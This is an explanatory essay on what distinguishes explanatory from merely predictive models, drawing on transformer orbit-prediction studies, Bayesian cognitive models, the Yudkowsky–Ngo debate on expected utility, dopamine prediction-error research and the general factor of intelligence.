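Some neuroscientists doubt that explanation requires much beyond prediction. Thompson reports that Ilya Nemenman judges a model by whether it predicts new data and new experiments with as few parameters as possible, and that Jonas Kubilius also puts predictive power first. Thompson offers Balmer's formula as a counterexample. But new experiments often change the conditions, which makes Nemenman's standard more demanding than it sounds, and Balmer's guess about further series would have failed it. Thompson doesn't consider description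 inferior, but worries that scientists will stop looking for an explanation if they think they already have one.

### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary orbits have a history much like that of hydrogen's lines. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that this already gave him more understanding than tables of observed positions, because he could derive the tables from a compact geometric model. Isaac Newton then derived the ellipses from a law of force:

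F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler never saw. For example, if the sun had four times its mass and the earth circled it at the same distance, a year would last six months.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It became extremely accurate. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

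They then trained the network a little further, or fine-tuned it, on each of several small new tasks. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to work out simple quantities that depend on the masses, positions and velocities. In 100 such tasks, with 100 examples each, it often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

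The most direct test was predicting forces. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

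Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They saw something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, and their training task required only the legal moves. In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 also did mostly poorly at inferring forces from ten examples per solar system, although nobody had told them that the numbers were forces. Much stronger models exist now, so the language model result may be out of date.

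Critics have questioned both the network's design and the test. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way positions were represented by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no initial information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and checked which quantities they could read from its internal activity with a linear formula, scoring a perfect reading as 1.

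| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short memory represented forces, as in Newton's theory, and the one with a long memory represented ellipses, as in Kepler's. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

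so a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The long-memory network also predicted more accurately, because fitting many points makes it less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the more descriptive of two models. But even the short-memory network may not have learned Newton's full law. Every orbit in this dataset had a sun of the same strength, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

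Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and read the force from the original network without changing it. In 50 tests on unfamiliar solar systems, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. Reading the force from the raw positions in the same way reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to read. They also found that the sun's mass was always the same in the fine-tuning data, and that fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

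This is a serious problem for the test on our solar system. It is less clearly a problem for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew the stars' masses for that test from a wide range. They also anticipated the method that Internò and colleagues used, and objected that it may be possible to read many quantities from a network's activity, whether or not the network uses them.

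Later work supports both sides in part. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that five of six video models, without direct training on physics, reproduced all the physical laws in its tests after seeing two seconds of motion. It argues that a model that has learned a law can still produce a wrong video, because it also needs the right starting state and has to carry it forward. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit models with added physical information. A model forecast orbits better when it was also trained to estimate the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. But a better reading of a physical quantity did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. To test whether a network uses a force that can be read from it, researchers would have to change that force inside the network and see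 whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's law requires.

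## What evidence makes a simple model explanatory

The orbit network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, yet researchers still disagree about whether it learned the law behind their motion. Psychologists had a similar argument much earlier, because many of their theories have free parameters and fit the data closely. Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit alone is poor evidence for a theory. They could find no theory in the history of psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

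Roberts and Pashler point out that a reader needs to know how flexible a theory is, how much the data vary and how likely other outcomes were, and that a good fit shows none of these. Suppose a theory of memory predicts that people who study a list of 20 words will recall 12 of them an hour later, and the volunteers in an experiment do recall 12 on average. This result would give the theory little support if an adjustable rate of forgetting let it produce any number from 0 to 20. The same would be true if the experiment was so small that the true average could be anything from 5 to 19, or if every earlier experiment of this kind gave an average between 11 and 13, so that anyone could have guessed the result.

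Two other psychologists, Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe, answered with six theories they thought had gained support through good fits. Three came from outside psychology, including Kepler's. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler said these three showed good practice, because anyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theories. Kepler's ellipses, for example, exclude most of the paths a planet could take. They found flaws in the three psychological examples.

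### Predictions that can fail

A model therefore has to rule out outcomes that could have occurred. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a measure of how much this is worth. For two models, A and B,

new odds = old odds × P(result given A) / P(result given B)

where the odds are those of A against B. Suppose an experiment has ten equally likely outcomes. Model A names one of them, and model B allows all ten and gives each a probability of 1/10. If A is right, the ratio is 1 to 1/10, so the odds improve by a factor of 10 in A's favour. Someone who thought A was 20 times less likely than B now thinks it is only twice as unlikely. After another success of the same kind, A is five times as likely as B. If A had named the wrong outcome, it would have been finished.

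A model can also make a less risky prediction. If it gives one outcome a probability of 55% and the other nine 5% each, the result favours it over model B by 5.5 to 1 when the first outcome occurs, and favours model B by 2 to 1 when any other outcome occurs.

Suppose a modeller waits for the result and then adjusts a model to match it. The modeller would have matched any of the ten outcomes, whether or not the idea behind the model was right. The probability of a match is 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the match is no evidence for the idea.

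Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, calls a test strong if the theory might plausibly have failed it. The strength of a test depends on what people already expected as well as on the theory. If common sense gave the named outcome a probability of 90%, observing that outcome would favor model A over common sense by only 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

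It is often hard to say what a theory of a whole mind rules out. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) divides such theories into a fixed architecture of memories and learning mechanisms, and variable content such as knowledge, skills and parameter values. An architecture without content produces hardly any behaviour, so few observations could contradict it. Adding content produces behaviour to test, but any success may then be due to the content rather than the architecture.

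This matters for short formulas because they usually specify only the fixed part. Rosenbloom draws a comparison with Newton's law of gravitation, which predicts that the force grows with mass and shrinks with distance even if nobody fills in the values. Some architectures have also passed this kind of test. Researchers used the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus about what a humanlike mind must contain, to predict how circuits in the human brain connect, and it did better than standard models from neuroscience.

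The ten-outcome example also shows why advance predictions are valuable. Someone who privately tried ten models, each naming a different outcome, and published the one that matched would appear to have a 10 to 1 success. Readers usually can't tell how many versions a modeller tried, and publishing the prediction before the experiment removes this doubt. In principle, a model deserves just as much credit for matching a known result, provided the modeller could not have adjusted it to fit. Bohr's theory deserved credit for the hydrogen lines that Balmer had already described, because Bohr had not fitted his constants to them.

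When a theory strongly implies an effect, failing to find that effect counts against the theory. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, distinguish research that tests a theory from research that uses a theory to suggest where interesting effects might be. In the second kind, the theory doesn't strongly imply any particular effect. A researcher who finds one reports it as support, but a researcher who finds nothing has no reason to give up the theory. The theory can therefore accumulate many reported successes without being tested.

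### Rivals, interventions and limits

A model has to beat named rivals, preferably the best ones available, because Bayes's rule always compares a model with something else. Beating random guessing is not enough. A model of people's choices might do so by a million to one, but if the rule "people do what they did last time" does just as well, the evidence supports both equally.

Two good rival models may fit every observation equally well. Suppose that people with quick reactions tend to do well on reasoning tests. One model says that quick reactions make people reason better, and another says that good health improves both. A survey of reaction times and test scores can't show which is right, however many people take part. Testing a drug that speeds up reactions and changes nothing else could, because only the first model predicts that the drug would raise scores. The ability to predict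 the effects of interventions is central to Woodward's account of explanation.

To explain behaviour, a model's quantities must also be measured independently of that behaviour. If a woman takes an umbrella on a dry day, someone can say that she thought rain was likely, or that she especially dislikes getting wet. If both her belief and her dislike can be adjusted afterwards, the theory that people act on their beliefs and desires will fit whatever she does. If someone had asked her that morning how likely she thought rain was, only the strength of her dislike could still be adjusted.

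Finally, a model should state where it fails. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues discuss the theory that coffee makes people alert. If researchers measured alertness with a game, and people did worse at it after coffee because some of them became jittery, many would blame the game and keep the theory. Philosophers use the term "protective belt" for the assumptions that people blame instead of the theory, such as the assumption that the game measures alertness.

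Blaming the game may well be right here. But if a theorist can always blame an extra assumption after a prediction fails, no result can count against the theory. By contrast, users of the gas law know in advance that it is inaccurate for cold, dense gases, so a bad prediction about warm, thin air would count against it.

### Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists had a large dispute over these standards in 2012. Many of them had been explaining perception and thought with Bayesian models, in which the mind combines new evidence with what it already knows, following Bayes's rule or something close to it:

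P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before considering the evidence E. The likelihood, P(E given H), is the probability of E if H is true.

Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, illustrate Bayes' rule with a blood test for a cancer that 0.5% of patients have. The test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has a 33% chance of having the cancer, because false alarms outnumber the few true cases. Doctors usually get such problems badly wrong. In one study, 95 out of 100 gave an answer close to the test's detection rate. Bayesian modellers could accept this and still propose that the mind follows the rule unconsciously, such as when judging speed.

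Objects often seem to move more slowly when they are hard to see, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 with a prior that favours slow speeds. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 km/h with a spread of 100, and that the eyes register a car at 100 km/h. In clear air, the eyes are uncertain by about 10 km/h, and the best estimate is

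100 × 100² / (100² + 10²) = 99 km/h

In fog, the uncertainty might be 50 km/h, and the same formula gives an estimate of 80 km/h. The prior lowers the estimate more when the evidence is less reliable.

Bowers and Davis object that Weiss and colleagues chose the prior because it produced the illusion. Weiss and colleagues had said they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects often seem to move faster when they are hard to see. Two Bayesian modellers replied that a different prior, which rises again at high speeds, could fit that result too. So the general approach could fit an illusion in either direction.

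Bowers and Davis found the same flexibility in other models. Dennis Norris's model of reading used a word's frequency as its prior, and he said the prior could also include other influences, such as the age at which people learn the word. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie studied goalkeepers, who save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going but usually jump early. They suggested that jumping early is still optimal, because conceding a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, modellers could have called that optimal too, because it minimises goals.

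Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. (Norris was one of the four authors.) A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, and experiments can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and no experiment can refute it directly. It proves its worth by producing models that make new and correct predictions, or it becomes unproductive. They point out that the germ theory of disease and evolution by natural selection are frameworks in this sense. (The free-energy principle's defenders make a similar distinction.)

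They also said that Bayesian models are no more flexible than others, but that their flexibility is easier to see because the modeller has to write down the prior. In a neural network, the corresponding assumptions are implicit in the architecture, the training data and the learning rule.

The main defence of simple mathematical models of intelligence is that they explain why the mind works as it does. Their defenders compare them to aerodynamics, which explains what a wing must achieve without describing a bird's muscles and bones. Someone who knew every circuit in a pocket calculator but didn't know that it did arithmetic would hardly understand it.

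Some Bayesian models meet the standards for explanation well. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as how long a man of a given age would live. They took the prior from real statistics, so they couldn't adjust it to match the answers. Ma and colleagues compared Bayesian models of visual search with seven non-Bayesian ones. Griffiths and Kalish predicted that when information passes from person to person, as in a game of whispers, and each person learns in a Bayesian way, the message should drift until it reflects people's priors, regardless of the original message. Researchers can test this prediction with any kind of material.

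Another exchange concerned a case in which people look irrational. If one lever pays out 70% of the time and another 30%, a player who always presses the better one wins 70% of the time. People tend to divide their presses 70 to 30, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Bowers and Davis explain this with a simple network that repeats a choice until it fails. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people sample one possibility from their beliefs and act on it, because thinking longer takes time and effort. If so, people should choose the better lever more consistently when more money is at stake. This suggestion protects the theory from an awkward result, but it also adds a prediction that experimenters can test.

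Bowers and Davis replied with *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012). They agreed that all models have free parameters and that a framework should be judged on whether it is productive. But they said that Bayesian modellers rarely compared their models with serious alternatives, and sometimes used feeble ones. They also doubted the models' answers to "why" questions, since another set of priors might fit just as well and give a different reason for the same behaviour. They wanted Bayesian models to make novel predictions that non-Bayesian models miss. A later critique, *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, adds that selecting which tasks and models to report can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

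Griffiths and colleagues are right that nobody should expect one experiment to refute a framework, but this limits what a successful model can show. If Bayesian modellers could also have built a model for the opposite result, the success supports that model's particular assumptions but is weak evidence about whether minds in general are Bayesian. The lifespan study is better evidence than the original speed model because the statistics that fixed its prior could have led to wrong predictions.

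### Expected utility as a theory of intelligence

Expected utility theory is a still more general proposal. It says that an agent should choose the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o), summed over every outcome o

where P is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action a, and U, the utility, is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. Suppose the woman with the umbrella gives a utility of 8 to carrying it in any weather, 10 to walking without it and staying dry, and 0 to getting wet. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should take it. At 10% she should leave it.

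The usual argument for expected utility theory is that agents who violate it waste resources. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three pennies less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards expected utility as a simple structure underlying capable minds of any kind, and has drawn strong conclusions from it about the danger of advanced AI.

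In a long written conversation in 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful advance predictions made with his deep theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky said that there weren't many, because shallow common sense already covers what the theory predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, whose prediction that people will enjoy sex looks unimpressive because everyone already knew it. He argued that the prediction is still evidence, because creatures in a world without evolution might have longed to roll down hills instead, and no other theory of the mind specifically predicts the desires we have.

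Likewise, he said, the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone making money one way, they will look for another. He thought the Apollo programme was even better evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains got people to the moon. In his view, a pattern can carry over to such different problems only if it is very simple.

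Ngo agreed that fitting past data counts for something. But people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and he considered advance predictions the most reliable protection against this. Evolutionary psychology is a good example, because it has obvious successes but many people have misapplied it. Ngo found it strange that a theory could make such strong claims about future AI without improving researchers' understanding of anything they could already check. A deep theory should have applications that nobody foresaw when it was proposed.

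Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimisation anyone has, and that people who refuse to reason from them will use some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who has to guess which way is north and walk, with less confidence than a person with a map. He also predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo replied that this did not yet count as a successful prediction. It was hard to test at the time, but researchers can now test it on AI systems that solve novel problems.

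In later comments, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was judging two kinds of idea by one standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and people came to trust it because of predictions such as the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is mathematics, so nobody expects it to make predictions of that kind. With mathematics, we should ask how we know that a particular thing in the world behaves like the abstraction. Another commenter argued that conservation of energy follows from symmetries in the laws of physics, so someone who understands the connection can't coherently imagine energy not being conserved while everything else stays the same. On this view, a critic should point to a specific way in which expected utility theory might not apply to AI, instead of asking for a list of predictions.

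Ngo accepted the distinction but said he first needed to know whether the abstraction was precise enough to make any predictions. He suspected that, outside a few artificial settings, "expected utility" might work more like a metaphor, as when people say that money "flows" without treating fluid dynamics as a theory of the economy. He wanted predictions so he could tell a precise idea from an evocative one.

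The alignment researcher John Wentworth then made a prediction that he hadn't seen anyone test. A bacterium needs energy and many chemicals, and it can often turn one chemical into another and back. He predicted that at any moment one could give every chemical a "value" such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

Suppose turning A into B uses one unit of fuel, while turning B back into A uses none and yields none. The cell should turn A into B only if B is worth at least as much as A and the fuel together, and turn B into A only if A is worth at least as much as B. These conditions can't both be true if fuel has any value, so the cell shouldn't run both reactions at once. This is fairly obvious with two reactions, but the same rule forbids wasteful loops through any number of chemicals, which would be hard to spot without it.

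Wentworth allowed for exceptions, since a cell might burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly. One commenter asked what could then refute the theory, since a failed prediction would apparently just lead people to find a hidden purpose. Another defended Wentworth by arguing that if an inventor showed physicists an engine that beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, they would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics. Wentworth added that if biologists investigated a wasteful loop and found no hidden purpose, that would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

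This is an improvement because it identifies which reactions should not occur together and what to look for if they do. It still needs to be compared with a specific competing explanation. Natural selection favours cells that don't waste fuel, and a biologist could make much of the same prediction from that fact without mentioning utility. Even if the prediction succeeded completely with bacteria, we still wouldn't know whether an AI that can prove theorems pursues its goals in the same way.

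Expected utility theory already makes some risky predictions about people, and one of them fails. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people, 82%, took the certain money. If nothing is worth 0, this means that

U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400)

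which simplifies to 0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500). But when the choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% took the chance of 2,500, which implies the opposite. No set of utilities allows both.

Yudkowsky could reply that people only approximate the theory and that more capable agents would follow it more closely. The money-swapping argument gives some reason to expect this. To test it, someone would have to say in advance how capable an agent must be and how closely it should then follow the theory.

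Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a direct test in a later conversation. Ngo expected AI systems to become better at scientific research than people of low ability before the systems had general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that they wouldn't. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but this settles the disagreement only if we can tell whether those systems have general intelligence, and the two had no agreed way to measure it. When Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before it reached general intelligence, Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind" and added that his theory didn't imply that he should know.

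The mathematics of expected utility is sound, but by itself it doesn't rule out anything a brain or an AI system might do. The claim that intelligent systems approximate expected utility maximization is empirical, and most of Yudkowsky's examples do little to support it over rival theories. A theory that explained human success by language and accumulated culture would also predict that people want things, evade regulations and eventually build rockets.

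### Dopamine and prediction errors

One commenter suggested that the successes of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, might count as applications of expected utility. Neuroscientists have tested a formula from reinforcement learning against data from the brain.

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release. An older idea was that it signals pleasure, as when a thirsty monkey gets some juice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Their formula is

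δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the animal's prediction of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the predictions are right, V(t) equals r(t) + γV(t + 1) on average, and δ, the reward prediction error, averages zero. The animal raises its prediction when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative.

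In the experiments, monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got juice. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and γ is 1. The formula then gives these errors:

| Event | Reward now | Next prediction | Current prediction | Error | Typical response of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 | A burst |
| Light after training | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 | A burst |
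| Juice after training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after training | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | A pause |

Schultz and colleagues reported three findings that match the model. Before training, the dopamine neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired in response to the light and not the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped at the moment the juice would normally have arrived, more than a second after the light. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons they recorded behaved in these ways. If dopamine simply signalled pleasure, the expected juice should still have produced a burst.

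The account meets several of the tests at least in part. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the learning method in the early 1980s from data on how animals learn, so nobody designed the formula to match these neurons. Much of the recording came before the comparison, though, so the model did not predict the three findings in advance. It did make new predictions. If several cues lead up to a reward, the burst should move to the earliest reliable cue, and leaving out a cue in the middle should cause a pause. Montague (1996) also used the theory to predict how people would choose in a card game.

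The model's treatment of time was its weakest part. It gives each moment after the light its own adjustable weight so that it can learn when the juice is due. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of these moments.

According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of the later work, nearly all the early evidence was correlational. The neurons might have signaled errors without causing any learning. Optogenetics let researchers test whether they did cause it, by making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off with a laser.

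Steinberg and colleagues used the technique in 2013 to study an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound predicts sugar water. The researchers then present the sound together with a light, again followed by sugar water. The rat normally learns little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward and the error is close to zero. Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error by activating dopamine neurons when the sugar water arrived. As the theory had predicted, this intervention led the rats to respond to the light later as a sign of sugar water. Rats stimulated at other times did so much less.

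Other experiments support this. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, reports that animals press levers to stimulate their dopamine neurons and avoid places where researchers have suppressed those neurons.

But these results don't establish exactly what animals learn from the signal. In the original theory, an error changes a single number, the value of a cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The rats learned which event followed which, even without a reward, but the cues didn't gain value of their own. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, also argue that groups of these neurons carry information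 about what was unexpected, which a single number for reward could not do.

Jeong and colleagues made a more direct challenge in 2022. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and 50 rewards follow, each just after a tone. Looking back, a tone preceded every reward. Bayes's rule turns this into a forward prediction:

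P(reward given tone) = P(tone given reward) × P(reward) / P(tone) = 1 × 50/100 = 0.5

On this theory, dopamine signals an event whose causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues devised tests for which this theory and the usual prediction-error model made different predictions. In one, mice got drops of sugar water at random times. Their dopamine response grew with experience, as this theory had predicted. The prediction-error model gives no reason for that growth, because the drops never became predictable.

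Qian and colleagues (2025) taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards at other times. The dopamine response to the odour fell, but it stayed the same if a second odour signalled the extra rewards. A prediction-error model that represented the waiting time between trials reproduced this pattern, and Jeong and colleagues' model did not. But the prediction-error model's success depended on choosing a suitable representation of time, much as some Bayesian models depend on choosing a suitable prior.

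Burke, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that when rewards were ten times as far apart, mice learned about as much in the same total time from a tenth as many rewards. A standard prediction-error model that learns a fixed amount from each trial doesn't predict this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a review from the same year, still calls the 1997 evidence compelling and says the match between the formula and the neurons' activity continues to impress newcomers. Researchers widely accept that dopamine responses often resemble reward prediction errors and can drive learning, but they disagree about whether the brain computes those errors in the way the formula describes.

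Even if the formula is exactly right, it models one component of learning, not general intelligence. It specifies how to correct a prediction of reward once an animal has one. It doesn't explain how the animal recognises the light, remembers it until the juice arrives or works out how to reach the lever.

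## Models that summarise measured performance

The dopamine formula came from a theory of learning, and neuroscientists later compared it with recordings. Three well-known models of general ability came from measurements instead. The general factor summarises people's scores on mental tests. Neural scaling laws relate a language model's errors to its size and training data. Centaur is a language model trained to reproduce the choices people make in psychology experiments. All three fit their data well, but what explains the patterns is much less clear.

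### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different mental tests are correlated because every test partly measures one general ability, which he called *g*. If scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the simplest version of his model is

score on test i = λ_i × g + e_i

Here λ_i is the test's loading, or how strongly the score depends on *g*, and e_i covers everything specific to that test, including luck. Two tests can then correlate only through *g*, and Carnegie Mellon University's *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009) shows that their correlation is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a reasoning test 0.7, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

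Add an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.6 and a memory test with a loading of 0.5, and the model gives all six correlations:

| | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | 0.30 |

The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives the same number each time: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168. Real scores could easily have broken this rule. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, reports that they did break it once psychologists looked at larger and more varied sets of tests. Psychologists then added more factors. In the usual modern version, *g* sits at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability below it.

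As a summary, *g* works well. It accounts for a share of the variation in scores equal to the average squared loading, which is 43.5% for the four tests above. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the typical figure at 40–60%, though Shalizi thinks it is usually nearer a third. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that *g* predicts education, job performance and health, and that values of *g* from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

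The share of variation is weak evidence about causes, though. Whenever all the correlations are positive, the leading factor must have a positive loading on every test. Shalizi set the correlations between five imaginary tests to random positive numbers, and over 1,000 trials a single factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average. A similar analysis of ten features of cars gave a leading factor that roughly measured a car's size, but this factor doesn't make the engine powerful.

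*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of understanding the general factor of intelligence, *g*. It could be like temperature, which causes several thermometers to give similar readings, or like an economic index, which summarises many numbers but doesn't cause them. The statistics of *g* look the same either way. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what *g* would be if it were a cause. Candidates include brain size, working memory and how fast the brain processes information.

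### Correlations without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in the 1910s that Spearman's pattern can arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random sample of them. He simulated this with a deck of cards and 5,220 dice rolls.

Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. The vocabulary test uses 640 of them and the reasoning test uses 490. On average they share 640 × 490 / 1,000 = 313.6 abilities, and their correlation is

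313.6 / √(640 × 490) = 313.6 / 560 = 0.56

This is the same correlation as before, although no ability matters more than any other. In general, a test that uses a fraction z of the abilities looks like a test with a loading of √z.

Shalizi ran a larger version with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which all the tests shared. A single factor passed a standard test of fit and accounted for 48% of the variation, though the average over 1,000 repeats was 29%. Scores from real intelligence tests fail the same test of fit, so the scores from this version of Thomson's model, if anything, fit a single factor too well. Sampling from several pools of abilities would produce several factors. *Measuring mental capacity* compares an updated version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and calls the two "statistically indistinguishable".

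In 2006 Han van der Maas and others proposed a different alternative, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an explanation in an arithmetic lesson, for example. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another:

rate of change of x_i = a_i x_i (1 − x_i / K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j / K_i, summed over every other ability j

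Here x_i is the level of ability i, a_i is how fast it grows, K_i is the limit it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. K_i depends on the child's genes and environment. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

Take two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, that each have a limit of 100 and help each other with a strength of 0.3. Both settle at 143. If another child has a limit of 120 for reasoning, that child's reasoning settles at 165 and vocabulary at 149, although the limit for vocabulary is the same as before. If the two limits vary independently and equally from child to child, the final abilities have a correlation of

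2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55

With many abilities, much weaker help is enough, and some abilities can even hinder others. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if every pair of abilities helps each other equally, the correlations are exactly those of a one-factor model with equal loadings. They think all three accounts could be partly right. As Thomson's model implies, it is hard to design a test that uses only one mental process, and it would be odd if abilities never helped each other. Some abilities, such as working memory, may also matter to many others.

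### Telling the three apart

More correlations from a single sitting won't settle this, but the three models differ about how abilities develop.

Mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in vocabulary will later gain more in reasoning, and vice versa. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, a 2017 study of 785 adolescents and young adults, found both effects. The researchers expected them to be stronger in younger children. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, then tested this on 227 children who took the tests at about ages six, seven and eight. The standardised effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning was 0.33 and 0.45 over the two intervals, compared with 0.20 in the older group. Mutualism also fitted better than a model in which *g* drove both abilities, even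 after a penalty for its extra parameters. When the team simulated 1,000 datasets from that *g* model, their method correctly selected the *g* model in 999 of them.

This is a good advance prediction, because the lead author received the children's data only after the journal had accepted the first paper. But the simulation covered only one alternative explanation. Vocabulary and reasoning might also rise together because of something else that changes from year to year, such as the quality of teaching.

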